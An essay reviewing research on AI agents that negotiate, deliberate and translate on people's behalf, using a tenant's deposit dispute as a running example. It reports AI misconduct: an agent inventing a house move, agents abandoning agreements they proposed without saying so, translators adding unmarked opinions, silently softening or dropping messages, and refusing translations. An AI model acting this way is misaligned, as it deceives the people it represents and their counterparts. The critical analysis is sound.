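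Participants rated deals negotiated by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. But fairness ratings don't measure how much someone gained from a deal. A seller might consider both $38 and $65 fair for a broken bicycle and still much prefer $65.

The participants' rankings of their results are more relevant, but the 17-to-11 preference for Opus was inconclusive about whether people notice a weaker agent. With only 28 people, only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant. Even if 70% of people truly preferred Opus's results, a test this small would miss that preference about half the time.

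One agent breached candour by inventing a house move in its messages. Liu's search for known secrets would have missed the false detail because it was not in the agent's instructions, as would a measure of surplus, because the detail had no effect on a price.

Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, the pilot is good evidence that the stronger model caused the better prices in this market. It's much weaker evidence about other markets, because the volunteers worked for the company that made both models and were trading with colleagues they would see again. Their enthusiasm is even harder to generalise. In Anthropic's survey, 46% said they would pay for such an agent, but only 52 of the 69 volunteers finished it.

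### What a loyal agent should say

An agent that says almost nothing to avoid the harm of disclosure can still do badly, as Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) show in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*. In their experiment, two agents drew on a shared stock of resources, such as wood and stone, to complete private projects. Each agent could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the stock of any resource, neither earned anything.

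Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash) played 720 four-round games. When the agents' goals conflicted most, conversation raised their joint earnings from 18% to 63% of the possible maximum. Even when their goals were fully compatible, conversation raised joint earnings from 57% to 87%, because the agents still had to coordinate their orders.

These agents played for themselves, not for a principal, and they gained by explaining which resources they needed. A representative can often explain its principal's priorities without revealing the principal's limit. In the deposit dispute, the tenant's agent could tell the landlord that staying until the end of May matters more to her than the last few hundred euros. That could lead to the deal in which she gets €900 back and stays. If the agent added that she would settle for €600, the landlord would have little reason to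 offer €900. Even knowing her priorities gives him some leverage, since he could demand more money for the extra weeks.

Talking did not guarantee that the agents would keep their agreements. They ordered too much in about 16% of rounds, and an AI model used as a judge classified 42% of those failures as cases where an agent had abandoned an agreement. Sometimes that agent had proposed the split itself. In its private notes, it worked out a new plan from scratch without mentioning its proposal.

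Yao and colleagues then had one pair of models play with full knowledge of each other's projects. Joint earnings rose from 80% to 85% of the maximum, but the agents abandoned agreements almost as often as before (14% of rounds, compared with 15%). They were also twice as likely to repeat a poor allocation that they could have improved.

Agents may have broken some of the agreements deliberately, because they could earn more by taking extra resources. The study can't fully separate betrayal from forgetfulness, but the difference might not matter to a principal. If the tenant's agent promises the bicycle to one buyer and then sells it to another, the first buyer will blame the tenant.

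### Adviser, coach or delegate

The tenant could avoid some of these risks by negotiating herself, with an AI's help. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of dividing the work between the user and the AI. An adviser recommends a move, which the user can accept or change. A coach comments on a move the user has already planned. A delegate makes the move itself, and the user can't alter or veto it.

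The 243 participants played in 81 groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Every group played three games, one with each kind of help. All three kinds used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could ignore the help on any turn. The table shows group gains as a share of the maximum possible. Groups without AI in an earlier study achieved 0.537.

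| Help available | Would choose it again | Share of offers made with AI | Change in group gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser | 44% | 55% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | +0.084 |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. People who preferred the adviser often said they liked keeping control, and some of those who rejected all three didn't trust AI to decide for them.

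Zhu and colleagues write in their abstract that groups gained significantly only with the delegate. But this result is no longer significant after the paper's own correction for three comparisons, which raises the p-value from 0.033 to 0.10. The evidence that individual players gained is weaker still. Using groups from an earlier study for comparison also adds some doubt, though the researchers matched the recruitment, pay and rules.

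Their explanation is that people filter out good advice. Accepted offers created about 20% more joint value when players made them with the adviser's help than when they made them alone. But players changed 29% of the adviser's proposed offers, more often to make the trade smaller than to make it larger. The coach had even less influence, and about 70% of players kept their original offer after hearing its comments. Time pressure probably contributed, because the model took about ten seconds to respond and each turn lasted only 60 seconds.

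People's choice of help was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers deliberately didn't tell them how well the AI played, so wanting to check its moves was reasonable. Small, even trades may also build trust between people who will deal with each other again, a benefit the game did not reward. The tenant wants to know what she will gain, but the best evidence for the delegate concerns the gains of the whole group.

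Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent announces each move and carries it out unless the user objects within a set time. The tenant selling the bicycle could then stop a sale at €450 if she had just heard from a better buyer. The arrangement would protect her secrets only if she could also read the agent's messages before they went out. If she felt she had to check every message, using the agent might save her little work compared with writing to the buyer herself.

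## Representation in group decisions

At the tenants' meeting about the solicitor, the Portuguese tenant's agent could represent her faithfully, saying exactly what she would have said, and still give her no influence over the decision. Perhaps three of the five tenants have already decided to vote no, and nobody replies to the agent's argument.

An agent's accuracy in a group decision is separate from its influence. Accuracy is how closely the agent's words and votes match what its principal wants. Influence is how much the group's decision changes because the principal has a representative. The outcome test that Jarrett and colleagues proposed would give an agent a perfect score for losing a vote that its principal would also have lost in person.

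One person in a group of a thousand should have little influence on its decisions. Influence is unfair when some people get more of it than others for a bad reason, such as having an agent that writes longer messages.

### Measuring influence

Anthis and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured influence by having five agents divide a budget among four priorities. For privacy, for example, the priorities were requiring consent for the use of personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data, and giving people ownership of their data. In each round, every agent sent one message, and a separate model called the Policy Writer drafted the group's budget.

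The researchers then compared the final budget with the one each person had wanted beforehand:

Similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

Suppose a person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 across four priorities, and the group settles on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80. A score of 100 means the group adopted that person's budget exactly, and 0 means the two budgets fund none of the same priorities.

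If the final budget scores 80 for similarity to her wishes, it might have scored nearly as high without her agent. In one set of 6,000 simulated discussions, the final budget had an average similarity of 75.0 to the wishes of each person represented in the group. Budgets from other groups on the same topic, in which that person had no agent, averaged 68.8. So having an agent in the discussion added about six points on average.

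Anthis and colleagues chose budgets because written policies had concealed disagreement. In an earlier experiment, agents drafted rules for swarms of AI agents in 1,000 discussions, and agreed so quickly that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The people they represented, who were invented and played by a language model, rated their own group's rules 4.65 out of 5 for representing their views, but also rated another group's rules 3.97. A vaguely agreeable policy can please people who had no say in it, so high ratings are weak evidence that people influenced the policy.

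### What gave some agents more influence

The main experiment on influence used 5,947 discussions, again on behalf of invented people. The researchers had started 6,000, but models refused to discuss biological research in the other 53. They randomly varied six things about each agent, and five of them made a difference:

- *Length.* Agents with instructions to write longer messages had more influence.
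- *Cooperation.* Less cooperative agents had more influence.
- *Numbers.* Stating the person's preferred percentages helped. Exaggerating them helped too, but less than giving them honestly.
- *Speaking order.* Agents that spoke later in each round had more influence.
- *Model.* Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least, with GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in between.

Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no detectable difference.

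The paper gives exact effect sizes for a repeat of the experiment in which all the agents used Google's Gemini models. The figures for length and cooperation below hold only if each effect is constant across the range tested.

| Change to one agent | Gain in similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Aims for 100 words per message instead of 5 | about 3.4 points |
| Has a cooperativeness setting of 1 instead of 10 | about 3.1 points |
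| States the person's preferred percentages | 2.5 points |
| States exaggerated percentages | 2.1 points |
| Speaks fifth in each round instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Uses Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.3 points |

These effects are small on a 100-point scale, but large compared with the six points that a person gained from having an agent at all. Telling the agent to be long-winded added more than half that many points.

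Some of these advantages are easier to justify than others. An agent that states percentages gives the Policy Writer something definite to use, and a five-word message can hardly convey a view on four priorities. Giving people more influence because their agents refuse to cooperate or happen to speak last is harder to justify. The researchers varied each agent separately, so the results show what one agent gains over the others, but not what would happen if everyone told their agents to be stubborn. That might cancel the advantage and leave the group unable to agree.

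### What people thought of their agents

Anthis and colleagues then ran a study with 746 Americans, who each went through three processes in random order. In the direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing invented people. In the second, an agent briefly interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, using four mock interviews to represent everyone else.

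| Process | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| Direct discussion | 7.6 |
| Representative | 6.9 |
| Single AI | 6.1 |

According to the paper's summary, representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches a satisfaction questionnaire participants filled in after each process. On the ratings in the table, representatives closed just over half the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points). On ratings participants gave during each process, they closed about 40%. The fairness result is stronger because the remaining difference between representatives and direct discussion could be due to chance.

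None of these figures compares an agent with a meeting of people, because each participant was the only human in the direct discussion. One participant found it difficult to keep up with the "AI bots". Participants were evenly split when asked to compare being represented with a discussion among humans, but they had to imagine that discussion.

Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately and had said only things they would have said themselves. Differences in these judgments explained almost none of the remaining gap in satisfaction. So people who thought their agent was accurate still tended to prefer speaking for themselves, and making agents more accurate may not change that preference.

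Influence could be part of the reason. One participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled", and people with less cooperative agents were more willing to choose a representative over direct discussion. A stubborn agent pleases the person it represents and moves the result, so each person has reason to want one. This is a problem for designers, because a group of stubborn agents might make worse decisions.

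### The Habermas Machine

A group can also have an AI mediator draft a statement for its members to approve, instead of having AI agents represent them. The best-known such mediator is the Habermas Machine, from the project that supplied Jarrett and colleagues' test data. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom.

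A group, usually of five people, spends about 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the system shows the group the drafts that do best.
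5. The participants rank those drafts themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised drafts by the same method, and the participants vote again.

The mediator is also a kind of representative, since it uses the predicted rankings to cast simulated votes for each person before anyone sees a draft. When the researchers removed parts of the system to test their effects, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

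Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus. The result shows that the machine can do the task better than motivated amateurs, but not that it can do better than professionals.

The discussions also changed people's views. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. This did not happen when participants only read and rated each other's opinions. But views also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the effect may come from having a mediator rather than from AI in particular.

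Later work has tried to extend the method to more people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, propose that 1,000 residents could start at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could check the statements at every level for views that nobody had expressed, which would be easier than checking one summary of 1,000 opinions. The proposal still needs testing. Low and colleagues send agents instead because, they point out, mediators of this kind leave participants with as much to read and write as before.

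### Minority views

Whether a mediator treats a minority fairly depends partly on the measure used. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues used software to place each opinion and group statement on a scale from disagreeing to agreeing with the question, then calculated how much weight the statements gave to the minority side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the first statements was 0.29. After the critiques, it rose to 0.36.

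Suppose the majority's opinions average 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the minority's average 20. A minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at about 63, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at about 58. So the minority had slightly more influence on the final text than was proportional to its size, probably because people who disliked the first draft had more to criticise.

But participants' views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority in 20% to 26%. Outside raters also saw no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority view. A statement can be in the right place on the line without mentioning the minority's reasons. The tenants' statement might sound cautious about the landlord but leave out the previous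 tenant's deposit, which was the Portuguese tenant's main point.

A good average doesn't protect every group either. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) criticises the voting rule in the Habermas Machine, known as the Schulze method, because it lets even a slight majority override a minority. Suppose the five tenants are choosing between three statements:

| Tenants | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
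| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three | A: "We will not hire a solicitor." | B: "We will pay for one hour of advice." | C: "We will sue the landlord." |
| Two | C: "We will sue the landlord." | B: "We will pay for one hour of advice." | A: "We will not hire a solicitor." |

Statement A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the Schulze method chooses it. But two tenants rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so calling A the group's common ground would be strange.

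The paper argues for a rule that guarantees minorities some influence in every possible discussion and lets them avoid the statements they most dislike. For instance, if each side could strike out its last choice, only B would remain. Such a guarantee would matter even more with virtual tables. If two people at every table of ten hold the same view, a majority rule could eliminate it at the first stage, even though 200 of the 1,000 residents hold it.

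No voting rule can make up for a missing draft or a wrong prediction. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that the model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write non-standard English or struggle to express themselves. They suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that people can correct them.

### When a mediator should speak

The Habermas Machine produces statements only when its procedure calls for them, but a mediator in a live conversation also has to decide when to interrupt. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh et al., 2025) tested this with six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School, such as one between a drug company and a health insurer over a contract. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties.

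The researchers compared conversations with no mediator, a generic mediator and a "social" mediator. The social mediator looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions, reasoning errors and communication breakdowns before deciding whether to step in. The table shows how many percentage points agreement rose between the first ten turns and the last ten.

| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
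| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No particular style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The social mediator raised agreement by about four points compared with no mediator, both when the parties were accommodating and when they were competing. Its lead over the generic mediator was largest when they were competing. When the parties were putting off difficult topics, they reached less agreement with either mediator than with none. Each figure is an average of only 30 simulated conversations, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

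The language model GPT-4.1 scored how well the mediator's remarks addressed the problems in the conversation. These scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement rose afterwards. Liu and colleagues suggest that stubborn parties often rejected good suggestions, and that a skilled mediator may have to bring a hidden disagreement into the open before the parties can settle it. Another possible explanation is that the scores don't measure good mediation. GPT-4.1 was also the mediator in these tests, so it was scoring its own remarks.

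A more basic problem with the test as a measure of fidelity is that none of the study's five measures compares the final terms with the simulated parties' initial rankings of the possible terms. A mediator could therefore talk one side into a bad contract and still get an excellent score for agreement.

### The pull of the model's own views

Agents can also distort a group's decision by all leaning the same way. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* analyses this with a mathematical model of two people who each brief an agent. When a person has told the agent only part of what she wants, the agent fills in the rest from the language model's default view:

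Agent's position = λ × her wish + (1 − λ) × the default

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as she reveals more. The group's decision is the average of the two agents' positions.

Suppose the Portuguese tenant and one neighbour are deciding how much to spend on a solicitor. The model's default is €200, and each has told their agent enough for λ to be 0.5.

| She wants | He wants | Her agent says | His agent says | Agents' decision | Decision in person |
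| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €400 | €300 | €300 | €250 | €275 | €350 |
| €400 | €0 | €300 | €100 | €200 | €200 |

Two people who agree can get a worse decision from their agents than two who disagree. The agents' errors cancel out when the two people want opposite things, but add up when both want to spend more than the default, so the agents settle on less than either person wanted.

The neighbour who wanted €300 still gets a better result with agents because his wish is closer to the default. The agents' decision is €25 from his wish, while the decision in person would have been €50 away. The paper proves that the two people's combined loss, measured by squaring these distances, is never smaller with agents than in person, although one of them can gain.

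People in the model choose how much to reveal to their agents, and briefing an agent takes effort. People with opposing wishes reveal more, because each wants to stop the other from swaying the decision. People who lean the same way reveal less, because each can rely on the other's agent to make the case. The paper concludes that nobody reveals everything, but this follows from its assumption that complete disclosure would take infinite effort. When the paper accounts for people's time, agents can still be the better choice if attending in person takes enough of it.

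In this model the default affects an agent only before the discussion starts. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the language model's own political leaning as a debate went on. They also cite research in which groups of agents developed biases that no single agent had shown. An agent could therefore answer every question correctly in an interview with its principal and still abandon her position during the meeting.

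The budget experiments did not test for this, because they compared each result only with what people wanted. Also comparing it with the budget the model would choose when representing nobody would show whether the agents had drifted. The main experiment used agents from five developers, which may reduce any shared drift, but a service that used one model for everybody would not have that protection.

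### Democratic objections

Some critics object to delegating discussion however accurate the agents become, partly because people learn by taking part. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that organised public discussions are partly meant to educate, and that only the participants get this benefit. If the tenant sends an agent, she won't hear why her neighbours are worried about legal costs. The Americans in Anthis and colleagues' study changed their budgets almost as much when an agent spoke for them as when they spoke themselves. This doesn't settle the objection, because they stayed to rate the process while it ran, whereas a tenant at work would see none of it. Reading a summary of the best arguments on each side would give her some of what she missed.

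Another objection is that a discussion belongs to the people in it, and using a machine to seek agreement takes it away from them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar argument by a critic named Volpe, who points out that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised with consensus as its goal. On this view, optimising statements for approval may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, even if they approve of the result.

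Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply that the machine's statements are only proposals, which people can criticise, revise or reject. A statement can also record a disagreement, for example that the tenants agree the landlord is at fault but not on whether to pay a solicitor. This is a good defence of a mediator whose users still vote for themselves, but it doesn't apply when a person's agent writes the critique and casts the vote. If the agent spoke at the meeting but left the vote to the tenant, she would keep more control, and voting would take her a few minutes.

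Meetings also build relationships. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that private mediation leaves little room for trust and empathy, and that a policy people support in principle can fail if they don't trust each other to carry it out. The tenants would have this problem if they agreed to share a solicitor's bill without having met. But some people speak more honestly in private, and the tenant might be more willing to admit that she can't afford her share.

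The objection about unequal agents has the most direct evidence. Better models got better prices in Anthropic's office market, and some models and instructions had more influence than others in the budget experiments. Of the 746 participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate the system to gain influence. People could also manipulate a mediator by misstating their opinions to shift the group's statement toward what they want.

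Human meetings are also unequal, and Anthis and colleagues cite research showing that speaking time often depends on status and gender. Their agents used aliases and sent one message per round, which removes some of those advantages. The researchers also suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns to use whenever it likes, though nobody has tested how this affects the results. An organiser could go further by giving everyone the same model and word limit. The agents could then speak on equal terms, but they might not represent everyone equally well, because people whose wishes are furthest from the model's default would have to explain the most to be represented as well as others.

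## Control over what each side is told

Even agents that speak on equal terms are of little use to people who never receive each other's messages intact. If the Portuguese tenant and her landlord deal with each other only through one app, they know only what it shows them of each other's position. Whoever controls the app has gatekeeping power, which means they can influence what people do by controlling what each person learns about the other.

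Suppose she writes in Portuguese, "The carpet was already stained when I arrived. I did spill some coffee on it in June. If I don't hear from you by Friday, I'll see a solicitor." The agent translating her message has at least six ways to change how he responds.

| Change | What the landlord receives | What he may conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omit | The letter without its last sentence | There is no hurry. |
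| Soften | "If I don't hear from you by Friday, I may look for some advice." | She is unlikely to go to court. |
| Reorder | The letter with the coffee first | She is at fault and making excuses. |
| Frame | The whole letter under the heading "Tenant admits carpet damage" | The dispute is as good as won. |
| Delay | The whole letter, on Saturday | He has already missed her deadline. |
| Add | The letter plus "I understand that you have had costs too." | She would take less than €1,200. |

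Anyone who compared the two texts could spot the missing threat, the weaker wording and the invented sentence. The reordered letter still contains everything she wrote. The late letter could be a perfect translation, so a score for translation errors would not reflect the delay.

Human mediators use some of these powers openly. For *MedAIting with the Mediators* (2026), Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues interviewed 21 professional mediators, most of whom sometimes speak to each side separately. One mediator wanted software that would change "screw you" to "we need to talk" in a quarrel over who should have collected the children. People who hire a mediator expect some filtering of this kind, but the tenant and her landlord think they are reading each other's words.

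### Telling error, bias and steering apart

When the app omits a sentence from a letter, the cause may be an error, a systematic bias or deliberate steering. Errors have no consistent direction, so they hurt the tenant about as often as they help her. A systematic bias consistently favours one kind of person or outcome, even if nobody intended it. Steering is a bias that somebody chose, for example by instructing the app to keep disputes calm or by rewarding it for every settlement.

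Repeated tests can separate errors from bias. An auditor could have the app translate the letter 100 times and count how often the threat disappears, then do the same with a letter in which the landlord threatens the tenant. If the app drops three threats in each set, it is probably unreliable rather than biased. If it drops 30 of hers and two of his, it is biased, although the auditor should try other letters in case the wording of this one explains the difference.

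An auditor can't tell from the translations alone whether anyone intended the bias. The auditor also needs evidence of what people at the company intended and knew, such as the app's instructions, the goals its developers trained it for, and test results the company saw before release. Another useful test is to change who pays for the app. If it favours landlords when landlords pay and tenants when tenants pay, the bias is unlikely to be an accident of training. If a company discovers a profitable bias that it never planned and decides to leave it alone, the bias becomes at least partly deliberate, even though the translations haven't changed.

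*The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a post on the interpreter's blog rpstranslations, describes a case from February 2025. NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, discontinued AI subtitles that relied on Google Translate after the system mishandled the name of the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims. The islands have a different name in Chinese, so a translator takes a side by using either name alone. A system trained to produce likely words may pick a name only because it is common in the language it is writing. The subtitle would look the same if somebody had picked the name for political reasons, so it is hard to tell from the outside which happened.

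### Steering without a false statement

In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published a model of how far one person can influence another just by choosing what that person learns. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, but the same reasoning applies to a translation app.

Suppose a letting company receives hundreds of letters about stained carpets, all through one app. In 30% of these disputes, the tenant did not cause the stain. The company returns the deposit whenever it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the tenant did not cause the stain. Tenants who did cause it admit this in their letters. The app's provider earns a fee for each returned deposit, so it wants the company to return as many as possible.

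If the app translates everything, the company pays in 30 disputes out of 100. If the app leaves out every mention of the cause, the company learns nothing, its belief stays at 0.3 and it never pays. The provider does best with a rule in between:

1. Of every 100 letters, 30 contain no admission. The app translates these in full.
2. The other 70 contain an admission. The app leaves the admission out of a fraction q of them, chosen at random, and translates the rest in full.
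3. The company therefore receives 30 + 70q letters without an admission. The chance that the writer of such a letter is blameless is 30 ÷ (30 + 70q).
4. The company pays only if this is at least 0.5, so 70q can't exceed 30, and q can't exceed 3/7.
5. At q = 3/7, the app removes 30 admissions. The company receives 60 letters without one, and pays all 60 tenants.

No other rule can do better. The company's belief that the tenant is blameless varies from letter to letter, but if it reasons correctly, its beliefs must average 0.3, the true share of blameless tenants. It pays only when its belief is at least 0.5. So if it pays in a share s of disputes, 0.5 × s can't exceed 0.3, and s can't exceed 0.6.

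Every sentence the company reads is an accurate translation of something a tenant wrote. The company also knows the rule, so it doesn't believe the letters are complete. Yet half of its payments go to tenants who damaged the carpet. A threshold of 0.5 means that a wrong payment costs the company as much as a right one is worth, so the 30 right payments and 30 wrong ones cancel out, and the company is no better off than if it had ignored all the letters.

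The 60% figure is based on the assumption that the company knows the rule and the app follows it. Without that assumption, the result depends on what the company believes.

| What the company believes | What the app does | Payments per 100 disputes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The app removes 3/7 of admissions | Removes 3/7 of admissions | 60 |
| The app translates everything | Removes every admission | 100, of which 70 are to tenants who caused the stain |
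| The app removes every admission | Anything | 0, even to the 30 blameless tenants |

A provider therefore gains most from a secret rule if its recipients are trusting. If they are suspicious, it gains more by publishing a rule and proving that it complies. An audit is thus less reassuring than it sounds, because an auditor who certified compliance with the 3/7 rule would give the company the confidence that the provider needs it to have. The company should ask what the rule is as well as whether the app follows it.

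### Whose mediator?

The example also assumes that tenants go on admitting fault. Another economist, Roger Myerson, studied mediators who have to rely on what people tell them. Salamanca's working paper *Mediation Design by an Informed Party* (January 2026) uses Myerson's approach to analyse a mediator who hears privately from an expert and then recommends an action to a decision-maker. The mediator can't verify the expert's report, and the decision-maker doesn't have to follow the recommendation. A workable plan must therefore give the expert no reason to lie and the decision-maker no reason to ignore the advice.

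The letting company has no reason to ignore letters under the 3/7 rule, but tenants have a reason to lie. A tenant who admits the damage gets her deposit back three times in seven, while one who keeps quiet gets it back every time. Once tenants learned the rule, none would admit damage. All 100 letters would then look alike, the company's belief would stay at 0.3, and it would stop paying. To reach 60%, the provider needs tenants who don't know how the app works, or another source of facts, such as dated photographs.

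Salamanca points out that an analysis of mediation has to specify who designs the process and what that designer wants. The mediator does what is best for the decision-maker in Mitusch and Strausz's 2005 version of the model, and what is best for the expert in Salamanca's 2024 version. Both mediators give everyone good reason to be honest and to follow the mediator's advice, so a mediator can meet these two conditions and still serve one side.

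In the 2026 version, the expert picks the mediation plan after learning the facts, so her choice can reveal them. If a tenant insisted on an app known for leaving out admissions, the landlord could guess that the tenant had something to admit. A side that picks the mediator therefore can't always exploit the choice fully.

An AI mediator that a company describes as neutral might be designed to maximise the number of agreements, the total benefit to both sides or the company's fees. What it tells each side would depend on which of these goals it has. A mediator designed to maximise the number of agreements has reason to hide from a tenant that her landlord expects to lose in court, because she might hold out for more if she knew.

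### What language models change

*ETHICA-MT* (Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in six languages on situations where ethical approaches to translation conflict. Current models mostly defaulted to representing the source faithfully, and they varied in how well they could follow a different approach when asked. The evidence of distortion comes mainly from texts about politics and from insults.

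*Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation* (Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, 2026) examined how three models translated controversial texts between Hebrew and English, including terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria". ChatGPT-4 tended to moderate the texts in a left-leaning direction when translating into English and showed a right-leaning bias when translating into Hebrew. A Hebrew speaker and an English speaker arguing through it could each have received a slanted version of the other's case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 were more faithful, so language models need not have this bias. All three models are now old.

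A much larger study, *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (Lerner and Yvon, 2025), measured translation quality instead of slant. Five models translated 23,386 sentences from European Parliament speeches, each available in 21 languages, in all 420 directions. For each direction, the study ranked eight political groups by how closely the translations of their speeches matched the official ones, from 7 points for the best-translated group to 0 for the worst. A model with no bias would average 3.5 points for every group.

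| Group | Average points, using COMET |
| --- | --- |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 5.8 to 6.7 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 5.2 to 5.8 |
| Members outside any group | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| European United Left/Nordic Green Left | 0.3 to 0.9 |

The models translated the large mainstream groups best and the outsiders worst, with no overall advantage for left or right. Some of the gaps were small. On BLEU, which compares wording, one model's translations into English averaged 41.6 for the Socialists and Democrats and 39.8 for the United Left. The scores are automatic, and some of the difference could come from the subjects each group talks about, though party still had an effect when the researchers checked for this. Speakers from small parties are more likely to sound clumsy or unclear, even if nobody intends it, but a lower score doesn't mean that a translation changed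 anyone's argument.

Researchers disagree about whether such biases come from the first stage of a model's training, on vast amounts of text, or from the second, on sample answers and ratings. *On the Political Fairness of Multilingual Large Language Models* links the quality of a model's translations to how well the model predicted the same kind of text after the first stage, and concludes that the second stage hardly matters. Bladon and Bent (2026) found that the second stage is a significant source of geopolitical bias. These may be different biases with different causes. If the biases come from the first stage, steering is a less likely explanation, because developers choose what a model learns far more deliberately in the second.

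Models also settle political questions without telling the user. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour", without naming the language. The requests, written in 17 languages, produced 15,680 responses. When the models translated into a language other than English, they most often chose Russian. All eight translated into Russian when the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, and into Arabic when it was in Hebrew. Requests in Portuguese produced Spanish translations. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked more often than the others which language the user meant.

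Few people would make such a request, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary translation. Another language model sorted the responses, and the researchers caution that a model's choice of language may come from its training data and doesn't show that it holds a political view. Many of the models filled a gap in their instructions by guessing who was whose enemy. The more useful finding is that they often did so without explaining the guess.

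Models have also reportedly added opinions to translations. GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* describes translations of Russian government statements in which the model added a sentence calling the statement false. The addition was not marked as a note, so a reader could think the Kremlin had admitted to lying. The added sentence may well be true, but the speaker did not say it. The post also describes models replacing "Biden" with "US President Biden", which could make an attack on him sound neutral. It gives no counts, so these could be rare accidents or routine behaviour.

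### Softened insults and refusals

Evidence that models tone down language is mostly indirect. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Taboo for You?* that GPT-4o-mini systematically made sensitive texts milder when paraphrasing them, greatly reducing derogatory and taboo words without being asked to. Paraphrasing is close to translation but gives a model more freedom. In *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), Google Translate turned "hijo de puta", literally "son of a whore", into "jerk". If the tenant had used the Spanish phrase, this translation would have made her seem only irritated to her landlord.

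Better instructions can help models keep offensive language when they translate. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) reports that worked examples had this effect in translations from Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that, across 207 languages, several systems almost never made a text more offensive than the original. The test sentences were inoffensive to begin with, so the test could detect added insults but not omitted ones.

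Models sometimes refuse to translate. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 refused only 0.55% of translations and PaLM-2 only 0.12%, though both models are now old. The refusals were also erratic. "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated into Polish but triggered a filter when the target language was Czech. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by Meta researchers and others, describes refusal as a key risk when a model trained for safety has to translate abusive messages. After extra training on translation, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B never refused in the samples that people checked. Developers can therefore remove most refusals, at least from a small model.

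Translators have long disagreed about whether they should refuse to translate some material. Lambert, Inglada and Bywood (2026), in *EX:CHANGE 2026*, recall a 1994 debate at a British translators' conference. Some speakers wanted translators to refuse anything contrary to human rights, and others said that a translator should not be an "intellectual policeman". A human translator who refuses usually says so, and the client can hire another. If an app that translates between a tenant and her landlord refuses her angriest message and shows her an error, she can rephrase it. If the app drops the message without telling either of them, the landlord will think she chose not to reply.

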